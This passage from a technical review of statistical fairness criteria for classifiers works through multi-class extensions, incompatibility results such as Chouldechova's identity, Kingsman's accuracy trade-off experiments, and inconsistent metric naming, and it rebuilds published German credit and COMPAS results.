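An auditor who looked only at the first class would conclude that the model treats women and men almost alike. Grazioso and colleagues say that binary reduction hides disparities in this way, and they report underestimates of up to about 0.4. Their tables include a slightly larger one of 0.44 (0.34 against 0.78), for conditional demographic parity in the student data.

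For selection rates, though, the gap for a single class can only match or understate the native score, because the native score is the largest gap over all classes in the same predictions. The largest of the three binarized gaps equals the native score, 0.323. Each group's selection rates sum to one, so the signed gaps sum to zero, which is why the two smaller gaps, 0.049 and 0.274, add up to 0.323. One signed gap therefore determines the other when there are two classes, but an auditor needs two to determine the third when there are three.

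In the student data, with four groups defined by gender and international status, the largest binarized gap was 0.414 and the native gap was 0.484. The two can differ here because the native score takes the maximum before averaging, and the class with the largest gap can change from one test to the next.

Merging classes also changes the meaning of other measures, such as equal accuracy. A one-against-the-rest comparison no longer counts confusion between the merged classes as an error. For high income in the Adult data, the accuracy gap between the sexes was 0.125 after binarizing the predictions and 0.037 without binarizing. Among students, the model trained to separate "enrolled" from the rest had an accuracy gap of 0.404, compared with 0.243 without binarizing.

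Merging classes can also make equalized odds fail when the native criterion holds. Suppose a lender offers premium loans, standard loans and refusals. In both groups, 40% of applicants who merit a standard loan get a premium one, and nobody who merits a refusal does. Among applicants who don't merit a premium loan, half of group A and three-quarters of group B merit a standard one. The false positive rate for premium loans is then 20% in group A and 30% in group B. The lender treats applicants with the same true class identically, so the gap comes only from the mix of applicants in the merged class.

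These results support the recommendation to use native measures, but the paper is wrong to call the native figures "ground truth". International men made up 0.68% of the students, so each test included only a few of them, and one or two errors could change their rates a lot. The largest of many noisy gaps tends to be larger than the true largest gap, so some of the 0.90 native equalized odds gap in the version with rebalanced training data is probably noise. The Adult classes are also artificial, since no lender or employer decides whether someone has a low income and more education.

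### What it means to extend a criterion

Grazioso and colleagues mark equal opportunity and predictive equality as "not generalizable" beyond two classes, but *MIFair* states that both "also apply to multiclass scenarios". The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ on what counts as extending a criterion.

Grazioso and colleagues require an extension to treat all classes alike. Equal opportunity depends on having one positive class, and there may be no obvious choice among three or more. They replace it with Diagonal Equality, which requires each class's recall, the share of its true members that the model identifies, to be equal across groups. They add Off-diagonal Equality, which requires each specific kind of mistake to be equally common across groups.

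We can check an extension by applying it to two classes and seeing whether the original criterion comes back.

| Multi-class criterion | What it becomes with two classes |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates for every class | Absence of disparate impact |
| Equalized odds for every pair of true and predicted classes | Equalized odds |
| Diagonal Equality | Equalized odds |
| Off-diagonal Equality | Equalized odds |
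| Predictive parity for every class | Equal false discovery and false omission rates |
| Equal accuracy | Equal overall error rates |

With two classes, Diagonal Equality becomes equalized odds, because recall for the two classes is the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Some earlier papers call it "multi-class equal opportunity", although equal opportunity is a weaker criterion. The multi-class version of predictive parity is also stronger than the original, as Grazioso and colleagues acknowledge.

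With three classes, Diagonal Equality is weaker than equalized odds. Suppose a lender correctly classifies half of the subprime applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, it rejects 15% of subprime applicants and upgrades 35% to prime. In the second, it rejects 45% and upgrades 5%. Recall is equal, but the errors hurt the second group far more. *Group Fairness Metrics* defines equalized odds using only correct predictions, which is sufficient for two classes but not for three.

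By contrast, Grazioso and colleagues prove that Off-diagonal Equality is equivalent to equalized odds for any number of classes, because if every kind of mistake is equally common across groups, so are correct predictions. They still call it a relaxation and keep it as a separate measure, which makes sense only when the criteria are checked with a tolerance. With three classes, gaps of 0.1 in two error rates can add up to a gap of 0.2 in recall.

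*MIFair* allows an extension to more than two classes either to focus on one class or to require equal distributions across all of them. Its formula for equal opportunity fixes the true class at Y = 1 and requires the distribution of predictions within that class to be the same for every group. With two classes, this is exactly equal opportunity, so it passes the test that Diagonal Equality fails. The drawback is that someone must choose which class is class 1. Predictive equality is harder to extend this way, because "Y = 0" could mean one other class or all the others merged, and merging brings back the problem with premium loans.

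*A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) takes a middle course by naming a set of advantaged labels, such as "is approved" for a loan. This suits lending, where premium and standard loans are both better than a refusal.

*MIFair* tested only equal selection rates on more than two classes, using a model that classified hair in photographs as blond, brown or black. Its training method reduced the mutual information between predictions and groups by 96% and lowered accuracy by at most 9.1%. Testing its version of equal opportunity on this task would have required choosing a hair colour as the positive outcome.

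## Which core criteria imply or exclude one another

The three core criteria amount to six equations, one for selection rates and five for error rates. Some of these could be dropped if they followed from the others, which depends mostly on the groups' base rates.

### Equal base rates: two criteria give the rest

Suppose two groups have the same base rate p, strictly between 0 and 1. The formula for the selection rate, s = pt + (1 − p)f, can be solved for the false positive rate:

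f = (s − pt)/(1 − p).

If groups have equal base rates, selection rates and true positive rates, they must also have equal false positive rates. Every other rate then matches too, because the base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate determine everything in a group's table except its size. So when base rates are equal, a model that is free of disparate impact and satisfies equal opportunity is also free of all five forms of disparate mistreatment.

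Neither criterion is enough on its own, as the comparisons of group 1 with groups 4 and 5 showed.

Other pairs work as well. There are fifteen ways to choose two of the six equations, and with equal base rates each choice forces the other four, except at special values. One exception involves equal false discovery rates and equal overall error rates. The overall error rate can be written as

p + s × (2 × false discovery rate − 1),

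so when the false discovery rate is exactly 50%, the selection rate drops out. Each extra batch of loans then removes as many errors as it adds. Group 2 of the bank example has this false discovery rate, and an invented group 12 matches it on both criteria but not on the rest.

| | Group 2 | Group 12 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 16 | 10 |
| False negatives | 4 | 10 |
| False positives | 16 | 10 |
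| True negatives | 64 | 70 |
| Base rate | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 50% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 32% | 20% |

Real groups rarely have equal base rates. Kingsman makes seven group comparisons across his four datasets, and the base rates differ in all of them, by 7 to 24 percentage points.

### Equal selection rates and equalized odds

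If two groups have the same t and f but different base rates, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

s₁ − s₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(t − f).

For the bank, this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the gap between its selection rates of 50% and 32%.

The gap is zero only if one of the factors is zero. When base rates differ, that means t = f, so the model approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate and its predictions are unrelated to the outcome. Conversely, any model with t = f and the same rates in both groups satisfies both criteria. Examples are a lottery and a model that approves everyone. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020) give this derivation in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* and note that such a model has little use, since the aim is normally a true positive rate well above the false positive rate.

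*Classification* proves the same result for scores with any number of values, but only when the true outcome is binary. The result can fail when there are three outcomes. Suppose a lender approves everyone who would repay on time, half of those who would repay late and nobody who would default. In one group, 40% would repay on time, 20% would repay late and 40% would default. In the other, the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%. The lender treats people with the same outcome alike and approves 50% of each group, even though its decisions depend heavily on the outcome.

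Equal selection rates also conflict with sufficiency, which requires equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates. Everyone with a positive outcome received either a positive or a negative prediction, so

p = s × positive predictive value + (1 − s) × false omission rate.

If all three rates on the right are equal across groups, the base rates are equal too. This holds even for a lottery, because when base rates differ, the people it approves in one group are more likely to repay than those it approves in the other.

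Equal selection rates and equal positive predictive values can hold together, provided that p₁t₁ = p₂t₂. With the bank's base rates of 50% and 20%, the bank could then approve only 40% of the repayers in group 1, even if it approved every repayer in group 2. The review by del Barrio and colleagues is confusing here because it uses "predictive parity" in two senses. Its general proposition, that statistical parity and predictive parity exclude each other, is about sufficiency. The next paragraph, which shows that they are compatible in binary classification, uses the term only for equal positive predictive values.

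### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed why predictive parity conflicts with equalized odds. There are two ways to write the number of false positives for each true positive. Among people with a positive prediction, it is (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Starting from the true outcomes, it is (1 − p)f/(pt). Setting these equal and solving for f gives her identity, where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

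FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have equal predictive values and equal false negative rates but different base rates, the right-hand side of the identity differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. Any two of these three rates can still match. For example, the bank could have a true positive rate and a positive predictive value of 80% in both groups if group 2 looked like the invented group 13.

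| | Group 1 | Group 13 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 16 |
| False negatives | 10 | 4 |
| False positives | 10 | 4 |
| True negatives | 40 | 76 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

To achieve this, the bank would have to be much better at spotting defaulters in group 13 than in group 1.

An exception arises when both sides of the identity are zero. A model with no false positives has a positive predictive value of 100% in every group, whatever the base rates, so it can satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds even if it misses many repayers. The exception given by del Barrio and colleagues is too narrow because it covers only perfect prediction.

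The exception shrinks if false omission rates must also be equal, because a model that misses some repayers misses more of them in a group with more repayers. *Classification* proves that separation and sufficiency exclude each other when base rates differ and the classifier has a nonzero false positive rate. Strictly, the proposition has one counterexample, a classifier that is wrong about everyone. Its false positive rate is 100% and its predictive values are zero in every group, so it satisfies both separation and sufficiency. The counterexample is harmless because reversing the classifier's predictions would make it perfect.

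Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for risk scores, which can satisfy calibration within groups and balance for both the positive and negative classes only if base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect. Kim and colleagues later derived this result from a more general incompatibility result about calibration.

The identity also shows that predictive parity held only roughly in the COMPAS dispute. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), are 1.04 and 0.64, so they are 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. If the predictive values were equal, the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate would also be 1.63 times as high. From the published error rates quoted earlier, that ratio is 0.62 for Black defendants and 0.45 for white defendants, which is 1.39 times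 as high. The implied predictive values are about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

Chouldechova calls the error rate gaps a "direct consequence" of predictive parity and unequal base rates. These conditions do require a gap, but they don't determine which error rates differ. For a given base rate and positive predictive value, the identity fixes only the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate. A tool with the same positive predictive values could have had equal false positive rates for both races if it had caught a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, so base rates alone don't explain why so many of the errors were false positives for Black defendants.

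### The three criteria Kingsman optimised

Kingsman trained models to equalize selection rates, true positive rates and overall error rates. These are related by a short formula. A group's false negatives are p − pt of its members, and its false positives are s − pt, so its overall error rate is

e = p + s − 2pt.

If s, t and e are each equal across two groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

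0 = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − 2t).

When base rates differ, all three criteria can hold exactly only if the true positive rate is one half. Defrance and De Bie (2025) reach the same value in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* by solving for the cells of the table. Equal selection rates, false positive rates and overall error rates also require a false positive rate of one half, by the same argument with the labels swapped.

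A model that meets all three criteria doesn't have to be useless, as two more invented groups show.

| | Group 14 | Group 15 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 25 | 10 |
| False negatives | 25 | 10 |
| False positives | 5 | 20 |
| True negatives | 45 | 60 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 50% | 50% |
| Overall error rate | 30% | 30% |

In both groups, repayers are more likely than defaulters to get a loan. The overall error rate equals the selection rate because setting t = ½ in the formula gives e = s. A group's selection rate must be at least p/2, the share of its members who are true positives, so the error rate in both groups is at least half the larger base rate.

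### Kingsman's experiment

The experiment used four public datasets. Adult, German and Mortgage appeared in earlier examples, and Bank records whether customers subscribed to a term deposit. Kingsman trained linear models with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate models, keeps the best and varies them to produce the next generation. The algorithm optimized for higher accuracy and smaller gaps between groups at the same time. He ran it 20 times on each problem, using 80% of the data for training. From each run he took the most accurate candidate whose gaps were no larger than 0.01.

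When he considered two protected characteristics together, the larger of the two gaps had to meet the limit. The average accuracies on the training data were as follows. (He reports nearly identical conclusions for the test data.)

| Rates with gaps of at most 0.01 | Adult: sex and race | German: age and sex | Mortgage: sex and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None required | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.868 |
| Selection | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.853 |
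| True positive | 0.821 | 0.782 | 0.863 |
| Overall error | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.864 |
| Selection and true positive | 0.697 | 0.754 | 0.745 |
| Selection and overall error | 0.774 | 0.771 | 0.838 |
| True positive and overall error | 0.711 | 0.772 | 0.859 |
| All three | No model found | 0.755 | No model found |

Imposing any one criterion reduced accuracy fairly little. Among the combinations, disparate impact with equal opportunity reduced it the most, from 0.832 to 0.697 on Adult. No model met all three criteria on Adult or Mortgage.

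### How far the one-half result explains the failures

The limit of 0.01 leaves some room around one half. Writing t̄ for the average of the two groups' true positive rates, the gaps are related by

e₁ − e₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − 2t̄) + (s₁ − s₂) − (p₁ + p₂)(t₁ − t₂).

If none of the three gaps exceeds 0.01, t̄ can differ from one half by at most

0.01 × (2 + p₁ + p₂) / (2 × |p₁ − p₂|).

The base rates in Kingsman's appendix give these ranges:

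| Dataset and characteristic | Base rates | Range for t̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 33.9% and 10.1% | 45% to 55% |
| Adult, sex | 31.2% and 11.4% | 44% to 56% |
| Mortgage, race | 51.7% and 40.1% | 37% to 63% |
| Adult, race | 26.2% and 15.8% | 38% to 62% |
| German, age | 36.6% and 28.4% | 34% to 66% |
| German, sex | 35.2% and 27.7% | 32% to 68% |
| Mortgage, sex | 51.9% and 45.3% | 28% to 72% |

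Kingsman doesn't report true positive rates, but we can use the equation to estimate them from the gaps of the logistic regressions he first trained without a fairness requirement. On Mortgage, the gaps by race quoted earlier imply that t̄ was above 90%, if white applicants had the higher selection and true positive rates.

To meet all three criteria on Mortgage, a model would have to lower that figure to 63% or less. It would then wrongly predict a refusal for more than a third of the white applicants who were granted mortgages, and its accuracy could not exceed about 80%, compared with 90.8% for the logistic regression. The one-half result explains much of the difficulty of meeting all three criteria on this dataset.

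It explains much less on Adult. The gaps by sex were 0.195 for selection rates, 0.169 for true positive rates and 0.122 for overall error, which imply a t̄ of about 50%, already in the middle of the permitted range. The lower bound on the error rate doesn't help either. It is half of the larger base rate, or 15.6%, so exact equality by sex would allow an accuracy of up to 84.4%, more than the unconstrained models achieved.

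The criteria don't contradict one another on Adult or any other dataset, because a model that tossed a coin for each person would give every group a selection rate, a true positive rate and an overall error rate of about 50%. When Kingsman found no model that met the criteria, it was because his linear models and search method were too limited to find one.

Part of the difficulty is probably that the models are linear. When two groups have equal selection rates and equal true positive rates, false positives must make up a larger share of the group with the lower base rate. For women in Adult, the extra share is (p₁ − p₂)t, or about 10% of all women when t is one half. The model has to approve many more women with low incomes without approving a larger share of those with high incomes, so it must rank women less accurately than men. The same linear formula has to do something similar for non-white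 people.

The search was also weak. A model that predicts a low income for everyone has selection and true positive rates of zero in every group, so it satisfies disparate impact and equal opportunity exactly. It would be 75.2% accurate on Adult, because that share of people have low incomes. A linear model with an intercept can make this prediction, yet the models that Kingsman's algorithm found for these two criteria averaged 69.7% accuracy. Even with only one protected characteristic, his figures imply an average of about 74.5% in the worse case. On Mortgage, the evolutionary search reached 86.8% accuracy with no fairness requirement, four percentage points below the logistic regression.

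Part of the fall from 0.832 to 0.697 comes from this search, so the two criteria do not necessarily require a loss that large. The search's results for that combination also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.068.

Bank is an intermediate case. Meeting all three criteria by age reduced accuracy on Bank by about 24%. The arithmetic alone requires a fall from 91% to about 84%, which is less than half of the loss.

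German was the exception, with little loss of accuracy under any combination. Kingsman suspected that this was partly because it has only 1,000 records. When he tested this by cutting Bank to a twentieth of its size, the loss from all three criteria dropped from about 24% to about 11%. This makes sense, because rates that depend on a few dozen people are easier to match by fitting the training data closely. German's base rates are also fairly close together, which widens the permitted range. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base rates for men and women in Mortgage are closer still, yet combining disparate impact with equal opportunity reduced accuracy there.

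For the German data, the appendix counts 700 bad credit risks and 300 good ones, but Verma and Rubin's results for the same data imply that about two-thirds of applicants were good risks. The appendix probably has the labels swapped. If the models used the swapped labels too, "equal opportunity" in the German column compares applicants who were bad credit risks.

Kingsman expected a clear trade-off between the fairness criteria themselves and was surprised to find only a small one. The gap equation may explain why the size of the trade-off varies. The criteria conflict through the term (p₁ − p₂)(1 − 2t̄), which is small when base rates are close or when the model finds about half of the positives.

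### Maximal sets of compatible definitions

Defrance and De Bie asked which definitions can hold at the same time when base rates differ. They considered the six core equations and treatment equality, which requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group.

Their method treats each definition as an equation in the cells of the groups' tables. Once the base rate is known, two numbers determine a group's table, so two groups have four unknowns. Each definition removes one, so two definitions normally leave two unknowns, three leave one, and four leave none unless one definition follows from the others.

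They call a combination "possible" if every cell can still vary over some range, and if this is true for a whole range of base rates. A possible combination is maximal if adding any of the remaining definitions makes it impossible. By this standard, all 21 pairs are possible, but only five of the 35 sets of three are, and no set of four is. (Their summary table repeats two of the impossible sets of three and omits two others, but the appendix covers both omissions.)

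The five possible sets of three are easier to understand in terms of rates.

| Equal across groups | What this requires when base rates differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, true positive and false positive rates | Predictions unrelated to the outcome | A lottery |
| True positive, false positive and overall error rates | False positive rate = false negative rate | Groups 1 and 2 |
| False discovery, false omission and overall error rates | False discovery rate = false omission rate | Groups 1 and 6 |
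| True positive rate, false discovery rate and treatment equality | Any two give the third | Groups 1 and 13 |
| False positive rate, false omission rate and treatment equality | Any two give the third | The previous pair with labels swapped |

In the second row, the overall error rate is an average of the false negative and false positive rates, weighted by p and 1 − p. The weights differ between groups with different base rates, so the groups' averages agree only if the false negative and false positive rates are equal. The bank's model meets this condition because both rates are 20%.

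The third row works the same way, with the selection rate providing the weights. Defrance and De Bie solved this case numerically because, in terms of cells, it is a quadratic equation that they describe as "not transparent". The condition is simpler when written in terms of rates, where it requires refusals and approvals to be equally likely to be wrong.

The fourth row follows from

FN/FP = (1 − t)/t × PPV/(1 − PPV).

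Two core criteria, equal opportunity and predictive parity, together imply treatment equality, provided that none of the denominators is zero. No single core criterion is equivalent to treatment equality.

The remaining seven maximal sets are pairs. Four combine equal selection rates with one other condition: equal false discovery rates, equal false omission rates, equal overall error rates or treatment equality. The other three combine equal true positive rates with equal false omission rates, equal false positive rates with equal false discovery rates, and equal overall error rates with treatment equality.

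Equal selection rates are the hardest condition to combine with others. The only possible set of three that includes them requires a lottery or something like it. By this standard, a useful model can therefore combine the absence of disparate impact with only one of the other six definitions at a time.

The standard gives odd results in some edge cases. It rejects the three criteria that Kingsman optimised because they fix the true positive rate at one half, although groups 14 and 15 satisfy them with informative predictions. It also accepts the set that only uninformative predictions can satisfy, which *Classification* counts as incompatible. Defrance and De Bie acknowledge the second result. Readers who want a usable model should check how a combination affects the predictions as well as whether it is on the list.

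Two criteria can be compatible and still make an unattractive combination. For COMPAS, Defrance and De Bie suggest that equal false positive rates and equal positive predictive values would be the most relevant pair, since being wrongly labelled high risk is the worst outcome for a defendant. With their base rates of 54% for Black defendants and 43% for white defendants, Chouldechova's identity implies that the true positive rate for Black defendants would have to be only 64% of the rate for white defendants. Defrance and De Bie find a large difference in accuracy between the groups under this pair. Equalized odds allows much smaller differences in accuracy, but with these base rates it would mean giving up predictive parity, which COMPAS's developer had used to defend the tool.

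## Using the reduction to compare papers

Two papers can both report results for "sufficiency" or "disparate treatment" but measure different things. To compare them, a reader has to reduce both definitions first, then check whether the reported numbers are enough to convert one result into the other.

### One name, several conditions

Bian and You define disparate treatment as

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1)|,

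the distance between one group's selection rate and the rate for everyone. It is zero for every group exactly when selection rates are equal, so it reduces to the absence of disparate impact. Zafar and colleagues, whom they cite, use the term for something else, the explicit use of group membership. A bank that lent to everyone with savings and never looked at the group would still show "disparate treatment" by this formula if fewer people in one group had savings. Under exact equality, the paper's disparate treatment, demographic parity and disparate impact are all the same criterion.

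Bian and You also call equality of opportunity "treatment equality", and define it by the gap in true positive rates. They credit the name to Berk and colleagues, who instead use it for comparing groups' ratios of false negatives to false positives.

"Sufficiency" has a similar problem. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) defines it as

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0),

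which is equality of positive predictive values alone. *Classification* also requires equal negative predictive values. Meanwhile, Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, point out that some authors define predictive parity to include both equations. So one author's "sufficiency" can be another's "predictive parity", and the other way round.

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula for the true positive rate but wrongly says that this rate is "also called the positive predictive value", which has a different denominator. Readers can rely on the formula.

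Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, use "disparate mistreatment" for the sum of two gaps, |t₁ − t₂| + |f₁ − f₂|, which is zero only under equalized odds. Kingsman measures disparate mistreatment by the overall error rate. Both papers use the Adult dataset, so a reader could easily compare their figures by mistake.

The bank's groups from earlier sections separate the two meanings in each case.

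| Name | Meaning in the papers above | More common meaning | Example where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Unequal selection rates | Explicit use of the group | Lending to everyone with savings: rates of 50% and 32%, group never used |
| Treatment equality | Equal true positive rates | Equal ratios of false negatives to false positives | Groups 1 and 2: both 80%, but ratios of 1 and 0.25 |
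| Sufficiency | Equal positive predictive values | Equal positive and negative predictive values | Groups 1 and 3: both 80%, but false omission rates of 20% and 13.3% |
| Positive predictive value | True positive rate | Share of positive predictions that are right | Group 2: 80% against 50% |
| Disparate mistreatment | Sum of two gaps | Any of five error rates | Groups 1 and 6: sum of 0.44, but no gap in overall error |

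Papers also use different names for the same condition, which is less dangerous than using one name for different conditions but wastes time. Friedler and colleagues call the positive predictive value "s-Calibration+" and the false omission rate "s-Calibration−", where s stands for the group. Garg and colleagues note that Hardt and colleagues use "matching conditional frequencies" for what most authors call calibration or test-fairness.

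*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) avoids most of this trouble because the names of its example metrics already specify the statistic. It lists selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate, positive predictive value and false omission rate, and gives a formula for each, so the reader has almost no reduction left to do.

### Rebuilding the German credit results

Verma and Rubin's paper is a good test of the reduction because they reported so many rates for one classifier. Three rates for each sex should determine every other rate that depends only on the four-cell table.

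The selection rate was 0.81 for men and 0.75 for women, the true positive rate was 0.86 for both, and the false positive rate was 0.70 for men and 0.55 for women. As calculated earlier, these give base rates of about 69% for men and 65% for women. Applying all these rates to 100 applicants of each sex gives the full tables.

| Per 100 applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 59.1 | 55.5 |
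| False negatives | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| False positives | 21.9 | 19.5 |
| True negatives | 9.4 | 16.0 |

The remaining rates are simple divisions. For men, for example, the positive predictive value is 59.1/(59.1 + 21.9) = 0.73.

| | Men, computed | Men, reported | Women, computed | Women, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
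| Accuracy | 0.685 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| False negatives / false positives | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The predictive values and accuracies match, apart from small differences that rounding can explain. The last row doesn't match, which the earlier check using the predictive values also showed.

Rounding can noticeably change the calculated base rate because the formula, (s − f)/(t − f), divides one small difference by another. If each published rate could be off by half a percentage point, the base rate could be anywhere from 62.5% to 75% for men and from 61% to 68% for women. These ranges overlap, so the three rates alone are not enough to show that men had the higher base rate.

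The formula from the previous section, p = s × positive predictive value + (1 − s) × false omission rate, avoids this problem because it takes an average instead of dividing by a small number, which keeps rounding errors small. It gives ranges of 68.2% to 69.4% for men and 64.1% to 65.4% for women, so men clearly had the higher base rate. This formula is the better choice when a paper reports enough rates to use either one.

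Rounding can't explain the discrepancy in the last row's ratios. Even the most favorable values that would round to the published selection rates and predictive values give at most 0.47 for men and 0.50 for women, well below 0.56 and 0.62.

Averaging over test sets could still be the explanation. Verma and Rubin used ten-fold cross-validation, which gave them ten small test sets. Suppose one test set has 2 false negatives and 2 false positives, and another has 2 and 6. The pooled ratio is 4/8 = 0.5, but the average of the two ratios, 1 and 0.33, is 0.67. Averaging ratios with small, variable denominators tends to raise the result, and both reported figures are too high. Predictive values have larger denominators, so averaging would change them less. But the paper does not explain how the folds were combined, so this is a plausible guess.

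The same check works on the hospital example in *Fairmetrics*. The example's selection rates and predictive values imply ratios of 1.03 for women and 3.38 for men. The package's output shows 1.03 and 3.24, and the difference is well within rounding error.

### How many of the 13 verdicts add anything

Verma and Rubin tested a classifier against 13 statistical definitions of fairness. Eight of them depend only on each group's four-cell table of outcomes and predictions, so a reader who has the rates for three suitable definitions can work out the results for the other five.

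| | Definitions and published verdicts |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Statistical parity (fails), false positive balance (fails), false negative balance (passes) |
| Follow from the starting point | Equalized odds (fails), predictive parity (passes), conditional use accuracy equality (fails), overall accuracy equality (passes), treatment equality (fails) |
| Also need the scores | Calibration and well-calibration (both partly pass), balance for the positive class (passes), balance for the negative class (fails) |
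| Also needs other features | Conditional statistical parity (passes) |

Equalized odds fails whenever false positive balance fails, so its verdict is the only one that readers can infer from the others. Judging the other four criteria requires the actual rates and a decision about how large a gap to accept.

Verma and Rubin don't state a tolerance, but the largest gap they accepted was 0.03 and the smallest they rejected was 0.06. Any cutoff between those values reproduces all their verdicts on the 13 definitions except the two on calibration, which they judged score by score. With a cutoff of 0.1, statistical parity, treatment equality and balance for the negative class would all pass.

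Verma and Rubin applied the four score-based definitions to the classifier's probabilities rather than its yes-or-no predictions, so these definitions are not redundant here.

### What the German data can't support

The published rates are mostly arithmetically consistent, but they may not describe men and women accurately. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, left this dataset out of their experiments, partly because encoding problems make it impossible to recover applicants' sex accurately. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, the widely used version "suffers from severe errors in the coding information". Verma and Rubin found no single women among the 1,000 records, which probably should have raised suspicion earlier. Friedler and colleagues, like many others, assumed that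 sex "can be derived" from the data.

The description of the corrected version also lists 700 good credits and 300 bad ones, which supports the earlier suspicion that Kingsman's appendix swaps these labels.

According to the description, the sample heavily overrepresents bad credits. If the sampling depended only on the outcome, this changes the base rates but not the true and false positive rates. Suppose the lender had ten times as many good credits for each bad one as the sample does. The same classifier would then predict good credit for 85.3% of men and 84.4% of women. The gap in selection rates would shrink from six points to less than one, while the gap in false positive rates would stay at 15 points. By Verma and Rubin's standard, the classifier would pass statistical parity.

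### What a paper has to report

The best thing a paper can print is the four counts for each group, on the test data. Everything in the binary case follows from them, including the sampling error. Garg and colleagues do this for an invented loan example with an orange and a blue group:

| | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 28 | 8 |
| False negatives | 12 | 12 |
| False positives | 8 | 4 |
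| True negatives | 12 | 16 |

The paper's text gives false positive rates of 0.2 for orange and 0.4 for blue, but its counts give 8/20 = 0.4 for orange and 4/20 = 0.2 for blue. The text therefore swaps the two rates, an error readers can detect only because the paper includes the counts.

For others to convert its results, a paper should report:

1. What Y = 1 stands for, and where the recorded outcome came from.
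2. The groups compared, including anyone left out, and the number of people in each.
3. The four counts per group, or the base rate with the true and false positive rates.
4. The cutoff that turned scores into predictions, and whether it differed by group.
5. The formula behind every summary number, including whether it uses a difference or a ratio, and signed or absolute gaps.
6. How the authors combined repeated runs or folds. Pooled counts are best.
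7. Whether the test data have the same base rates as the population where the model will make decisions.
8. The tolerance behind any claim that a model "satisfies" a criterion, with confidence intervals.

Confidence intervals matter because converting an estimate also carries over its noise. In the *Fairmetrics* example, the model's positive predictive value was 4 points lower for women than for men, but the 95% interval ran from 21 points lower to 13 points higher, so the result doesn't show whether predictive parity held.

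If a paper prints less than the full table, some criteria are still within reach.

| Reported for each group | Criteria a reader can check | What stays unknown without the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate only | Disparate impact | Every error rate |
| True and false positive rates | Equal opportunity, predictive equality, equalized odds | Selection rate, predictive values, overall error, ratio of false negatives to false positives |
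| Positive and negative predictive values | Predictive parity, sufficiency | Selection rate, true and false positive rates, overall error |
| True positive rate and positive predictive value | Equal opportunity, predictive parity, treatment equality | Selection rate, false positive rate, false omission rate, overall error |
| Selection rate and both predictive values | All of the above | Nothing, since they determine the base rate |

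Positive predictive value can vary widely with the missing base rate. The bank's model had the same true and false positive rates in both groups, but its positive predictive values were 80% and 50%. At those rates, the value would be 17% in a group where one person in twenty would repay.

If a paper doesn't report the base rate for a public dataset, readers can take it from another paper only if both papers filtered the records in the same way. For white defendants in the COMPAS data, the published error rates give a positive predictive value of 59% with Chouldechova's base rate of 39%, and 63% with Defrance and De Bie's base rate of 43%.

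A gap alone is even less informative, because it doesn't show how high the rates are. Krco and colleagues illustrate this with two repaired models that are equally accurate and each select men and women at equal rates. The first refuses a man whom the original model accepted, and so accepts a third of all applicants. The second accepts a woman whom the original model refused, and so accepts two-thirds.

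Sometimes a paper gives more away than it seems to. If it prints both the difference d between two groups' rates and their ratio r, the rate of the group in the denominator is d/(r − 1). Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, give both for a logistic regression on the German credit data, always comparing women with men:

| | Difference | Ratio | Implied rate, men | Implied rate, women |
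|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −0.164 | 0.836 | 100% | 84% |
| False positive rate | −0.300 | 0.700 | 100% | 70% |

The printed figures are medians over 25 runs, so the conversion is approximate. Still, in a typical run the model seems to have predicted good credit for practically every man, including those with bad credit. Men's overall selection rate of 94.5% fits this. The paper doesn't mention it, and the gaps alone give readers little reason to suspect it. Verma and Rubin also used logistic regression on this dataset, but in their results the false positive rate for men was 70%. The two papers' gaps therefore describe very different classifiers, and different groups of men, because Verma and Rubin left out single men.

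### Measures that move together

The reduction is algebraic. Researchers have separately studied whether fairness measures rise and fall together on real data. If they do, people might be able to report fewer of them, even when the measures are not equivalent.

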